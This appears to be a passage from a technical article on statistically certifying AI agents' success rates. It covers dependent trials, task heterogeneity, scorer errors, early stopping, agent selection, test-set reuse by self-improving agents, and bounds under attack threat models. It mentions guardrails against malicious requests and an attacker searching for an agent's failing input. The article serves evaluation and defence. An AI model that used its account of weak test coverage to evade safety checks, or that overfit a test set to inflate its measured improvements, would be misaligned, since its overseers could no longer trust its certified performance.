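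If an agent can't pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues let a human expert help. At each step, the expert goes down a list of the agent's possible next actions, from most to least probable, and picks the first one that makes progress. The further down the list that action is, the more the method reduces the estimated success rate. Even picking the first action halves the estimate, so adding ten trivial steps to a task divides it by about 1,000 while barely changing the true rate. The resulting number is neither a lower bound nor a usable estimate. On the same ten tasks, the results had almost no relation to the observed success rates, and one task that the agent completed in 20% of runs received an estimate that rounded to zero.

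## When trials are dependent, tasks differ or scores are wrong

The Clopper-Pearson guarantee requires independent, identically distributed trials and correct scores. If a test lacks either, the lower bound can be far too high even when the calculation is correct.

Suppose testers draw ten tasks at random from a large source and run the agent ten times on each, and it succeeds in all 100 runs. If they count 100 trials, the 95% lower bound is 0.970. If they count only the first run on each task, they have ten successes in ten trials and the bound is 0.741.

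Suppose the agent solves 90% of the tasks in the source every time and never solves the rest, so its success rate on a randomly drawn task is 0.90. The nine extra runs on each task only repeat the result of the first. The agent gets a perfect record whenever it can solve all ten tasks, which has a probability of 0.90¹⁰, or 35%. The bound of 0.970 is then above the true rate, so a procedure that should be wrong at most 5% of the time is wrong 35% of the time.

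### How trials come to share causes

Tests of software agents can break the i.i.d. assumption in several ways.

| Shared cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cached replies | Look for identical transcripts at temperatures above 0 | Turn off the storage of replies |
| Reused seeds | Log each trial's seed and starting conditions, and look for repeats | Give every trial its own seed from a list fixed before the test |
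| Leftover sandbox state | Compare the files, accounts and memory with the original before each trial | Start each trial from a fresh copy |
| Model updated mid-test | Log version numbers and times, and repeat some early tasks at the end | Use a fixed version, or start a new count after an update |

Cached replies do the most damage. If a server stores the first reply to a request and returns it every time, 100 runs of a task give no more evidence than one. An agent with a success rate of 0.50 would then succeed on all 100 runs in half of all tests. Many providers also store the processed prompt to save computation, but this is harmless because the model still generates a new reply each time.

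A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If ten machines each run ten trials and all start from seed 1, the 100 trials have only ten different sets of starting conditions. Leftover state can be harder to spot. If the sandbox keeps a file that the agent repaired in one run, the next run may pass without the agent doing anything.

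Testers can also check the results for signs of dependence, but such checks miss a lot. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. Pass rates for runs one to five differed by at most 1.4 percentage points, which is consistent with chance. On problems with mixed results, consecutively numbered runs agreed slightly less often than other pairs (49.7% against 51.9%), so there was no sign that one run affected the next.

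The researchers point out that they did not know the order in which the providers processed the requests, so neither check could have detected a model that changed during the hours of a batch job. The checks would also miss a cached reply that the server returned for all five runs, since the results would look like those of a problem the model always passes or always fails. The researchers suggest recording the time of each request or mixing the order of the requests.

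When an agent succeeds in all 100 runs, the outcomes cannot show whether the runs were independent, because every outcome is the same. Evidence of independence has to come from the logs and from how the testers set up the trials.

### The tasks on the list and the tasks they came from

Even if the runs of each task are independent, repeated runs on a few tasks can support either a claim about the average success rate on those tasks or a different claim about the average over the population they came from. More runs of the same tasks can make the estimate for those tasks as precise as the testers like, but they provide no information about other tasks.

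Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these two sources of uncertainty. Suppose testers draw M tasks independently and run each one N times. The variance of the pass rate, as an estimate of the population average, is then

Var = τ²/M + w/(MN)

Here, τ² is the variance of the success rates across tasks, and w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the success rate on task i. Extra runs of the same tasks reduce only the second term. For the agent that always solves 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, τ² is 0.09 and w is 0, so with ten tasks the standard deviation is 0.095 however many times each task is run.

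In a simulated example, Milletarì and Kundu drew 20 tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ran each task 20 times. The pass rate was 0.48. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, but the formula above gave 0.073, almost three times as large.

Real tests show a similar pattern. On average, the models in the LeetCode experiment passed 80% of the problems either five times out of five or not at all. Zhou and colleagues summarise this with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance between single runs that comes from differences between problems:

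ρ = τ²/(τ² + w)

The median correlation between runs of the same task, ρ, was 0.74 across models. Pooling N runs per task as if they were independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. At a correlation of 0.74, ten runs on each of ten tasks would provide about as much information on the population average as 13 independent trials.

For new problems, the pooled 95% intervals in the experiment were about half as wide as they should have been. In simulations based on three of the models, the intervals contained the population average only 60% to 72% of the time. For the 99 problems on the list, the intervals were about twice as wide as necessary and contained the true average almost every time.

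Neither paper's method gives a certificate for the worked example. Milletarì and Kundu note that their estimated standard error for a task is zero if all the task's runs succeed. Zhou and colleagues use a *bootstrap*, which draws repeated samples from the observed results to see how much the average varies. If every result is a success, every sample contains only successes, so the interval runs from 1 to 1.

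### A bound for the listed tasks

With one small correction, the ordinary Clopper-Pearson calculation works for the listed tasks even if some are much harder than others. The runs must be independent and divided equally among the tasks. If some tasks have more runs, the bound applies to an average that gives those tasks more weight.

The argument is simplest when every run succeeds. If the success rates in n independent trials are p₁ to pₙ, the probability of a perfect record is their product. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than the product of the same number of copies of their average, p̄:

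p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≤ p̄ⁿ

An agent with success rates of 1.00 and 0.80 on two tasks passes both with probability 0.80, compared with 0.81 if both rates were 0.90. Unequal difficulty makes a perfect record less likely for a given average success rate p̄. If p̄ is below α^(1/n), the probability of a perfect record is therefore below α, as it is with equal tasks. The bound of 0.970 is thus valid for the average over the ten tasks in the example.

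Differences between tasks also make other success counts vary less. The variance of the count is

n · p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term is the binomial variance, and the second reduces it whenever success rates differ between tasks. For example, an agent that always solves half of the listed tasks and never solves the rest has a pass rate of exactly 50% every time.

The exception is a record with exactly one success. Mattner and Tasto (2015), in *Confidence Intervals for Average Success Probabilities*, prove that the lower bound in this case has to be

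L(1) = α/n

instead of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n). For ten trials at 95% confidence, this reduces the bound from 0.00512 to 0.00500. To see why, suppose the agent has a success rate of 0.051 on one of ten tasks and never solves the others. The average is 0.0051, but the agent gets a success with probability 5.1%, and each time the uncorrected bound is slightly too high.

For all other counts, the Clopper-Pearson bound stays the same as long as the confidence level is at least 75%. The earlier program therefore needs only one more condition, to return α/n when k is 1.

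When exactly one trial fails, the upper bound needs the equivalent correction and becomes 1 − α/n. Two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals need no correction at confidence levels of 50% or more.

The correction has little practical effect, since a nominal 95% bound without it still has at least 94.8% coverage. But several papers had wrongly claimed that the ordinary one-sided bound needs no correction, a mistake that Mattner and Tasto suspect came from an unclear remark by Wassily Hoeffding. They also show that no other lower bound that rises with the count can be higher than theirs and keep the guarantee.

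The theorem also covers a model that changes during a test, as long as the change doesn't depend on the results. If the success rate is 0.98 for the first fifty trials and 0.90 for the next fifty, the bound applies to the average, 0.94. This bound is not very useful to a customer who will use only the newer version.

An agent with a high average success rate can still do poorly on one task. To bound the success rate on the hardest task, testers can compute a separate 95% bound for each task and take the lowest, which is 0.741 in the example. They don't need to divide α by ten, because the lowest bound can exceed the hardest task's true success rate only if that task's own bound does.

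### A bound for the population of tasks

The simplest way to bound the population average is to draw a new task for every trial and run it once. Each trial is then a single random draw of both the task and the agent's behaviour, so the trials are i.i.d. however much the tasks differ. If the testers had used their 100 runs on 100 different tasks and the agent had solved them all, the bound of 0.970 would hold for the population average. The agent that can solve only 90% of tasks would have had about a 1 in 38,000 chance of solving all 100.

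If testers have already run ten tasks ten times each, they can count only the first run on each task, provided they choose which run to count before seeing the results. They could also average each task's ten scores and apply Hoeffding's bound to the averages, but for a perfect record this gives a lower bound of only 0.613.

No method can give a bound above 0.741 for a perfect record on ten tasks without making assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks. Suppose the agent always solves 74.5% of the tasks in the population and never solves the rest. It would have a perfect record on ten tasks 5.3% of the time, and a rule that reported 0.750 for that record would be wrong each time. Extra runs on the same tasks don't change this probability.

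Repeated runs can still be worthwhile for a more precise estimate if new tasks are expensive. Zhou and colleagues show that the most efficient number of runs per task is

N* = √((w · cost of a task) / (τ² · cost of a run))

For the LeetCode data, running each problem more than once becomes worthwhile when preparing a problem takes more than about 3.5 times the resources of a single run. Five runs per problem would be the best choice if preparation took around 88 times the resources of a run. But for the median model, even unlimited repetition would make the interval only 14% narrower than a single run per problem would.

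A population bound also requires the tasks to be a random sample. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public LeetCode problems, so they call it an idealisation to treat these as drawn from a larger population. Milletarì and Kundu warn that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

Related tasks can reduce the amount of evidence, just as repeated runs do. Milletarì and Kundu analyse a benchmark with about 100 tasks in each of five business scenarios, such as booking and banking support. To claim that an agent would do well in a new scenario, testers would have to treat the scenarios as a random sample of only five. If an agent solved every task in the benchmark, the corresponding 95% lower bound would be 0.549, the same as for five successes in five trials.

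When testers draw tasks from a finite list without repeats, the draws are slightly dependent, but this does little harm. If the agent either always solves or always fails any given task, Mattner and Tasto's corrected bound still covers its average success rate over the whole list.

### How many tasks the agent does well

An average success rate of 0.90 may not be enough for a customer who will use the agent repeatedly on one task. If the agent always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest, it will fail every time for one such customer in ten.

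The same problem affects estimates of an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts. The earlier calculation converted a success rate of 0.087 into a 0.84 probability of at least one success in twenty attempts. That assumes every attempt has the same success rate. If the agent always breaks into 8.7% of targets and never into the others, the probability that at least one of twenty attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds is still 0.087.

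*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* has a method for customers who need reliable performance on one new task. Its example is an industrial robot in a new warehouse, where an occasional slip is acceptable but persistently poor performance is not. The method bounds S(B), the share of tasks in the population on which the agent's success rate is at least B:

1. Choose B, the overall confidence level 1 − δ, and a confidence level 1 − β for each task.
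2. Draw n tasks independently and run the agent m times on each.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound for each task at confidence 1 − β.
4. Count the tasks whose bound is below B, and call this number k.
5. Choose a whole number K from 0 to n − k and solve the following equation for ε.

P(V ≥ K) − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P(W ≤ n − K)

Here, V is binomial with n − k trials and success probability 1 − β, and W is binomial with n trials and success probability ε. By the theorem, S(B) is at least 1 − ε with confidence at least 1 − δ.

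V is the number of true bounds among the n − k that reach B. The method needs at least K of them to be true. W is the number of tasks below B in a sample of n if a share ε of the population is below B. K can take at most n + 1 values, so dividing δ by n + 1 lets the analysts try every K and keep the best result. If the left-hand side is negative for some K, that K gives no result. The researchers found that setting β to about δ/n worked well.

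They tested the method in four simulated settings. Two scored each run as a success or failure: a grid world where an agent crosses a slippery bridge, and a navigation task where a robot must visit coloured zones in a given order while avoiding others. The largest tests used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each, at 99% confidence and β = 0.0001. The certified shares stayed below reference values from 10 million runs in each setting, as they should.

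The guarantee needs a lot of data and is fairly loose. Even if every task's bound reaches B, the equation gives at most 0.928 with 200 tasks and 0.799 with 50. For the ten perfect tasks in the worked example, with δ = 0.05 and β = 0.005, each task's bound is 0.588, so the theorem certifies that at least 43% of tasks have a success rate of 0.588 or more.

A simpler calculation gives a higher bound from the same data. Score each task 1 if its lower bound reaches B and 0 otherwise. If the tasks are independent and each has the same number of runs, these scores are i.i.d. trials. A task with a success rate below B scores 1 only if its bound is false, which has probability at most β. If q is the probability that a task scores 1, then

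q ≤ S(B) + (1 − S(B)) · β

and therefore

S(B) ≥ (q − β) / (1 − β)

The testers can replace q with its Clopper-Pearson lower bound at confidence 1 − δ, based on n − k successes in n trials. For the ten perfect tasks, this gives (0.741 − 0.005)/0.995, or 0.739, instead of 0.43. For 200 tasks that all reach B, it gives 0.977 instead of 0.928. The theorem's bound is lower because it divides δ among 201 possible values of K and, at the best value, allows for two false bounds.

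If new tasks are easy to obtain, one run per task can sometimes support this stronger claim. An average success rate of at least 0.99 means that at most 10% of tasks can have a rate below 0.90, since otherwise those tasks would pull the average below 0.99. Testers can certify that average if the agent succeeds on all of 299 new tasks. But an agent with a success rate of 0.97 on every task would almost certainly fail at least one of the 299. To show that such an agent reaches 0.90 on most tasks, the testers need repeated runs.

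### When the scorer passes failed runs

All these calculations count successes according to a scorer, which may be a set of tests, a judge model or a person. Zhou and colleagues relied on LeetCode's hidden tests, which can miss errors, and had no additional tests to measure how often they did. Some failing verdicts were also uncertain, because the program exceeded the time limit in 7.3% of runs, and the same code can pass or fail this limit depending on the speed of the judging machine.

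For a lower bound, only wrongly passed runs are a problem. Let f be the share of failed runs that the scorer passes, and let q be the probability that it passes a run. Even if the scorer passes every genuine success, q can be no more than p + (1 − p)f. If L is a lower bound on q, it follows that

p ≥ (L − f) / (1 − f)

Testers can ignore genuine successes that the scorer rejects. Counting them would only raise the success rate p, so the lower bound remains valid without them.

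If the scorer misses a share f of failures, it catches only 1 − f of them, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 − L to (1 − L)/(1 − f). For 95 passes in 100 runs, L is 0.898. If the scorer misses a fifth of failures, the bound on the failure rate rises by a quarter, from 0.102 to 0.128, and the lower bound on the success rate falls to 0.872.

| Share of failures passed (f) | Lower bound, 95 of 100 | Lower bound, 3 of 10 |
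|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.898 | 0.087 |
| 0.05 | 0.892 | 0.039 |
| 0.10 | 0.886 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.872 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.795 | 0 |

A reliable agent has few failures that could be mistaken for successes, so even a poor scorer has a limited effect. When successes are rare, most runs are failures, and a small error rate can account for all the recorded successes. A person therefore needs to check each recorded success before testers claim that an agent has a dangerous capability. If the testers count only the confirmed successes, they can use the ordinary bound without correcting for f.

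### Estimating the scorer's error rate

In practice, f is also unknown, and testers have to find an upper bound for it from runs checked by hand. Suppose a careful reviewer has judged 100 independent runs to be failures, and the scorer passes 12 of them. The estimate of f is 0.12, but the true value could be higher.

The final result now depends on two bounds, so the testers divide α between them and allow an error of 2.5% for each. The 97.5% upper bound on f is 0.200, and the 97.5% lower bound on the pass probability for 95 passes in 100 runs is 0.887. The lower bound on the success rate is therefore

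(0.887 − 0.200) / (1 − 0.200) ≈ 0.859

Using the estimate of 0.12 instead of the upper bound would give a higher number, but without a guarantee that it holds 95% of the time.

The checked failures have to come from the same agent, test distribution and threat model as the main test. A weaker agent may fail in obvious ways, such as leaving a file empty, while a stronger one may produce a plausible wrong answer that the scorer accepts. The f measured on the weaker agent would be too low for the stronger one. The failures should also come from separate tasks, because a faulty test can pass every wrong answer to the same task.

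A reliable agent may take a long time to produce 100 failures. Testers can instead check a random sample of the runs that the scorer passed. Let v be the probability that a passed run is a genuine success, so that p is at least q · v. If a reviewer confirms all 50 runs in a sample of the 95 passes, the 97.5% lower bound on v is 0.928. Multiplying it by 0.887, the 97.5% lower bound on q, gives a lower bound of 0.823 on the success rate. Checking the other 45 passes would remove the need for a bound on v. If they were all genuine, the lower bound on the success rate would return to 0.898.

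## Stopping early, testing many conditions and picking the best agent

The Clopper-Pearson guarantee also assumes that the testers fix the number of trials in advance and compute a single bound. They may instead watch the results arrive and stop when the bound is high enough, or test many agents and report the best one. Both practices make the reported bound more likely to exceed the true success rate.

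### Why rechecking the ordinary bound fails

Suppose testers want to show with 95% confidence that an agent's success rate is at least 0.90. They run 29 trials and certify the agent if it never fails. Otherwise they continue to 46 trials and certify it if it has failed at most once, then to 61 trials with at most two failures, and so on. Each step would be a valid test on its own if the number of trials were fixed in advance. The table shows what happens to an agent whose success rate is just below 0.90.

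| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing this check alone | Chance of passing by this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| 76 | 3 | 4.7% | 10.3% |

The last column rises because each check certifies some agents that the earlier checks did not. To pass for the first time at 46 trials, the agent must fail exactly once in the first 29 and never in the next 17:

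29 × 0.10 × 0.90²⁸ × 0.90¹⁷ ≈ 0.025

To pass for the first time at 61 trials, the agent must fail exactly twice in the first 46, with at least one of those failures in the first 29, and then succeed in all of the next 15. The two failures can fall in 899 ways, which adds 899 × 0.10² × 0.90⁵⁹, or 0.018, to the probability of passing.

If the testers recomputed the 95% bound after every trial and never stopped, the bound would eventually exceed the true success rate with probability 1, for any rate strictly between 0 and 1. Similarly, Pace and Salvan (2020) show in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* that a researcher who keeps collecting normally distributed measurements and recomputing the ordinary 95% interval for their mean is certain to find two intervals that don't overlap.

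Testers who want only a few checks can fix them in advance and divide α among them. With three checks at 1.67% each, the failure-free check takes 39 trials instead of 29. Voráček extends this to an unlimited number of checks by looking only when the number of trials reaches a power of two, and allowing an error of α/(k(k + 1)) at 2ᵏ trials. These allowances add up to α. The gaps between checks can add many trials, though. With one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds, the lower bound for an agent with no failures is just under 0.95 at 128 trials, and the next check is at 256.

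### A bound that holds whenever the testers stop

A *confidence sequence* gives a bound after every trial, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these bounds are true at once. The testers can therefore stop at any time and for any reason.

Voráček explains one construction as a betting game. For each candidate success rate p₀, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every trial, at odds that are fair if the true rate is p₀. The gambler puts a share b of the money on success and the rest on failure. A success multiplies the money by b/p₀, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − b)/(1 − p₀). If the true rate is p₀, the average multiplier is

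p₀ · b/p₀ + (1 − p₀) · (1 − b)/(1 − p₀) = 1

so no way of choosing b makes a profit on average. A gambler who becomes rich is evidence that p₀ is wrong.

If p₀ is the true rate, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α (*Ville's inequality*). To see why when α = 0.05, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units. The average holding still cannot exceed the starting 1 unit, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1/20.

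The gambler still needs a strategy. One option is to divide the starting money evenly over all the fixed shares q between 0 and 1. After k successes in n trials, the total is an average, or *mixture*, of likelihood ratios:

W(p₀) = ∫ qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dq / (p₀ᵏ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᵏ), from q = 0 to q = 1

The integral equals 1/((n + 1) · (n choose k)), so W(p₀) reaches 1/α exactly when the binomial probability of k successes at p₀ is no more than α/(n + 1). The testers discard every candidate rate for which this happens, and the lower end of what remains is the bound. After n straight successes, it is

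L = (α/(n + 1))^(1/n)

With no failures, the bound then takes 158 trials to reach 0.95, compared with 59 in the fixed plan. Pace and Salvan trace the method to the statistician Herbert Robbins and point out that it stays valid with any positive weights on the values of q. The weights affect only how quickly the bound rises.

Part of the extra cost is avoidable, because this method guards against upper bounds that are too low as well as lower bounds that are too high. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) describes one-sided versions, in which the gambler bets only on rates above the candidate. With even weights on those rates, n straight successes rule out p₀ once

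(1 + p₀⁻¹ + p₀⁻² + … + p₀⁻ⁿ) / (n + 1) ≥ 1/α

The table gives the number of straight successes needed at 95% confidence.

| Required success rate | Fixed number of trials | One-sided sequence | Two-sided sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 43 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 88 | 158 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 449 | 984 |

If an agent fails early, the testers can keep running trials for as long as they like, whereas under the 59-trial plan a failure ends the attempt.

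Agent evaluations have begun to use such rules. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) tests speed-ups to a Python library proposed by Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each change, the program times the old and new code on randomly generated graphs. It checks the evidence after ten pairs of timings and then after every five more, and stops when the evidence in either direction reaches 100 or after 150 pairs. By Ville's inequality, the threshold of 100 limits the probability of error to 1% in each direction.

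### The Bayesian objection

*Knowing When to Stop*, a 2026 paper on evaluating language models, defends stopping early with the Bayesian argument that a posterior depends only on the prior and the data. It also warns that the decision to stop can be invalid if the model changes during the test or if items are chosen in response to earlier results.

The argument is correct about the posterior, but a buyer who rejects the prior can't rely on it for protection. With a uniform prior, 28 straight successes give a 95% Bayesian lower bound just above 0.90. An agent with a success rate just below 0.90 succeeds 28 times in a row 5.2% of the time, and checking the bound again after more trials raises its chance of passing, as before.

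The two approaches can use the same calculation. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) proves that keeping each rate whose posterior density is more than α times its prior density gives a valid confidence sequence. With a uniform prior, this is the two-sided rule above. The 95% guarantee holds for every success rate, even if the prior was a poor guess.

### Wald's sequential test

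Testers who have a particular success rate in mind can bet on that rate alone, which is the idea behind statistician Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*. Suppose the required success rate is 95% and the developer believes the agent succeeds 99% of the time. Each success multiplies the evidence by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and each failure divides it by 5. The testers certify the agent when the evidence reaches 20.

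An agent that never fails passes after 73 trials, and each failure adds about 39 to the number of successes needed. An agent with a success rate of 0.99 needs about 122 trials on average and eventually passes with probability 1. The same agent has an 87% chance of passing the fixed plan, which allows at most two failures in 124 trials. An agent with a success rate below 0.95 has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, because the evidence in its favor shrinks on average.

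Testing a weak agent could go on forever, so Wald's test has a second limit at which the testers give up. Giving up early can't produce a false certificate.

*AgentAssay* uses Wald's test to check whether an agent has become worse after a change. Its worked example compares a success rate of 0.90 with one of 0.80. Each failed trial doubles the evidence for the lower rate, and each successful trial multiplies it by 8/9. The agent passes the test when this evidence falls to 0.105 and fails the test when it reaches 18. These limits come from α = 0.05, the allowed chance of failing an agent whose success rate is 0.90, and β = 0.10, the allowed chance of passing one whose success rate is 0.80.

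A pass from this test is much weaker than a certificate for 0.90, because an agent with a success rate of 0.85 would pass about half the time. To certify 0.90, the testers would have to test 0.90 against a higher rate. They should also require a likelihood ratio of at least 1/α, because Wald's usual limit of (1 − β)/α keeps the error rate only approximately at α.

*AgentAssay*'s experiment covered ten combinations of model and scenario, drawn from four models and three kinds of task, with 25 repetitions of each. A fixed test used 100 trials and cost an average of $0.287. Wald's test used 22 trials and cost $0.064, a saving of about 78%. But the agents passed every run, so Wald's test stopped after 22 trials every time, with a reported standard deviation of zero. The 78% saving is therefore the result of applying the chosen settings to agents that never failed.

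Agents with success rates nearer the threshold need more trials. When the test compares 0.90 with 0.80, the paper's formula gives an average of about 54 trials at either rate, although the paper reports 52 and 34. A test with a fixed number of trials and the same error limits needs about 100, so the saving is closer to half.

*AgentAssay* also offers a "warm start", which starts the test with evidence from an earlier version of the agent. This can invalidate the guarantee. In the worked example, 20 earlier successes in 20 trials reduce the starting evidence to 0.095, below the passing limit of 0.105, so the new version would pass without being run.

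### Claims about 20 conditions

Now suppose the testers fix the number of trials but run the agent under 20 conditions, such as 20 kinds of misleading web page. The correction they need depends on what they want to claim.

To publish a separate bound for every condition and have all 20 hold at once with 95% confidence, testers should compute each bound with an error probability of α/20, or 0.25%. The chance that at least one bound is false is then at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. To meet a requirement of 0.95, an agent with no failures then needs 117 trials per condition instead of 59. Without the correction, an agent just below 0.95 in every condition would have a 63% chance of passing at least one of the 59-trial tests. GS and colleagues needed this kind of correction for their grid of noise levels, because a map of safe conditions includes a separate claim about each point.

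A bound on the worst condition needs no correction, for the same reason as the bound on the hardest task in a list. If j is the condition with the lowest true success rate, the lowest of the ordinary 95% bounds L₁ to L₂₀ is never above Lⱼ, so

P(min Lᵢ > pⱼ) ≤ P(Lⱼ > pⱼ) ≤ α

The testers don't need to know which condition is the worst. Since every other condition has a success rate at least as high, they can also claim that in all 20 conditions the agent's success rate is at least the lowest bound.

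Even a good agent may now fail, because it must pass 20 tests. With 59 trials per condition and no failures allowed, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time in every condition has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing them all. With 234 trials and at most six failures allowed per condition, its chance rises to 82%, but the testers have to run 4,680 trials.

If the testers report only the condition with the highest score, the ordinary bound fails, because this choice favors conditions that scored well by luck. The worst-condition argument does not correct for this. The same problem arises when a developer tests many agents and keeps the one with the highest score.

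### Picking the best of 20 agents

Suppose a developer has 20 agents, each with a success rate just below 0.90, and runs each one 29 times. A given agent has a 4.7% chance of a perfect record. The chance that at least one of them has a perfect record is

1 − (1 − 0.047)²⁰ ≈ 0.62

The developer would then report a 95% lower bound of just over 0.90 for an agent that is no better than the other 19. Choosing the winner after the test raises the chance that the reported bound is above the agent's true success rate from 5% to 62%.

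*Sample splitting* avoids this by using separate trials to choose an agent and to certify it. The developer picks the agent with the best score, discards the results and runs that agent 29 more times. Luck in the first round doesn't affect the second, so an agent with a success rate just below 0.90 has only a 4.7% chance of passing. The whole procedure takes 609 trials, but it could take far fewer. The first round only has to find a promising agent, and ten trials per agent might be enough for that.

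Alternatively, the developer can correct the original bounds by using α/20 for each agent. An agent with no failures then needs 57 trials to certify a success rate of at least 0.90, so testing all 20 agents takes 1,140 trials. In return, every agent that passes has a certificate, and the developer can choose among them by price or speed without further correction.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, combine both ideas to choose instructions for a language model that blocks malicious requests. They write the candidate instructions using one set of examples, then use a separate set to compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on each candidate's rate of missed attacks. With N candidates, each bound gets 1/N of the allowed error probability. Among the candidates whose bound is low enough, they choose the one that lets through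 the most harmless requests. The candidates' results are related because they all face the same attacks, but dividing the error probability is still valid.

If the certificate covers a population of tasks, the fresh trials need tasks that played no part in building or choosing the agent.

### Reusing one test set

Many developers test an agent, change it, retest it on the same tasks and keep the changes that raise the score. Each new version then depends on earlier results, so correcting for the number of tests is no longer enough. In the extreme case, an agent that has memorised the answers to 100 test tasks scores 100 out of 100 on its first official test but may fail every new task. Correcting for multiple tests would not help here, because the developer has run only one.

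*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, published in September 2026, studies this problem in agents that modify themselves. False improvements can come from picking the best of several changes, testing over many rounds and adapting to the test set. The paper's method, REUSE, deals with all three by restricting the information the system receives. In each round, the program that proposes changes receives only the identity of the accepted change, if any, without scores or individual task results.

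This restriction makes the possible influence of the test set countable. If each round proposes K changes and accepts at most one, then before round t there are (t − 1 choose m) · Kᵐ possible histories with m accepted changes. For a given history, and with the program's own randomness held fixed, the next proposals don't depend on the test set in any other way. An ordinary test is therefore valid for each one. REUSE divides α over all the comparisons that could arise, including those in histories that never happen:

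δ = α / (t(t + 1) · (m + 1)(m + 2) · (t − 1 choose m) · Kᵐ⁺¹)

With K = 8 and α = 0.05, each comparison in the first round gets an error allowance of 0.0016. In round 100, after three accepted changes, the allowance is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The number of tasks needed grows much more slowly than the allowance shrinks, because the evidence from each task multiplies. If half of the allowance goes to the decision and the new version solves every task that the old one solved, it must solve 11 extra tasks in the first round and 53 in round 100.

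The researchers tried the method on a program that predicts types of forest cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the process 30 times with each of two sizes of test set. They judged the accepted changes on 50,000 separate examples. With 2,000 test examples, the results were:

| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted changes per run | False improvements in 30 runs | Final gain, percentage points |
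|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the test set | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| α divided by all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Accepting the highest score gave the same final gain as REUSE, but about one in five accepted changes was not a real improvement. The experiment doesn't show how many of these false improvements came from adapting to the test set. Dividing α by the number of comparisons ignores adaptation, and it also produced no false improvements. With 10,000 test examples, its gain rose to 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19.

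Developers often want to know more than whether a change was accepted. Jawad and colleagues offer a second method for this, which first estimates the missed-attack rate from the examples used to write the instructions. If that estimate looks acceptable, the method checks it against the protected examples. If the estimate is conservative enough, the method reports to the search only that it held up. Otherwise it reports a rounded figure, which counts against a limited budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

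Neither guarantee holds if someone reads the failed runs on the protected tasks and uses them to fix the agent. The developer then needs new tasks for the next certificate.

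## What the bound covers under a threat model

A bound can meet every statistical condition and still offer no protection against an attacker. It limits the agent's failure rate on inputs drawn from the test distribution, and an attacker would choose different inputs.

Suppose an agent receives one of 1,000 equally likely inputs and always fails on exactly one of them, so its success rate is 0.999. A test of 299 trials has a 74% chance (0.999²⁹⁹) of missing the bad input, in which case the testers certify a success rate of at least 0.99 at 95% confidence. That bound is correct, but an attacker who knows the bad input can make the agent fail every time. An attacker who doesn't know it but has a copy of the agent can find it by trying the inputs one by one, which takes about 500 attempts on average.

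Let s(x) be the agent's success probability on input x, and P(x) the probability that a trial draws x. The certificate concerns the average:

p = Σ P(x) · s(x)

An attacker who can choose any input can reduce the agent's success rate to the smallest s(x). The average success rate p limits this worst case only weakly, because the failure rate on x can be as high as (1 − p)/P(x). With 1,000 equally likely inputs, the average failure rate must be at most 0.00005 to guarantee a success rate of 0.95 on every input. Certifying that takes about 59,900 trials without a failure, nearly the same number as testing each input 59 times. An agent that reads free text has far too many possible inputs for either approach.

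### Attacks from a fixed list

If the threat model limits the attacker to a fixed list of attacks, testers can bound the agent's success rate against the worst one. They test the agent against each attack, compute a separate lower bound for each, and take the lowest, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons. This bound also covers an attacker who picks from the list at random.

The bound doesn't cover an attacker who sees the task and chooses the attack to suit it. Suppose two attacks each defeat the agent on 10% of tasks, with no overlap. The agent's success rate is 0.90 against either attack alone, but 0.80 against an attacker who picks the more effective attack for each task.

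To cover this attacker, testers can redefine the trial. They draw a new task, run the agent on it once against each attack, starting fresh each time, and score 1 only if every run succeeds. For a given task, the probability of scoring 1 is the product of the success rates against the separate attacks, which can't be higher than the lowest of them. A lower bound from these trials is therefore valid against an attacker who picks the best attack for each task. With 20 attacks, certifying 0.95 takes 59 tasks, or 1,180 runs, without a failure. The method is conservative, since an agent that succeeds 99% of the time against each of the 20 attacks on every task would score 1 in only 82% of trials.

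A bound for 20 tested attacks gives no guarantee against a twenty-first, even one that combines two of them. Extending the bound to untested attacks requires a mathematical link between them and the tested ones.

### Randomized smoothing

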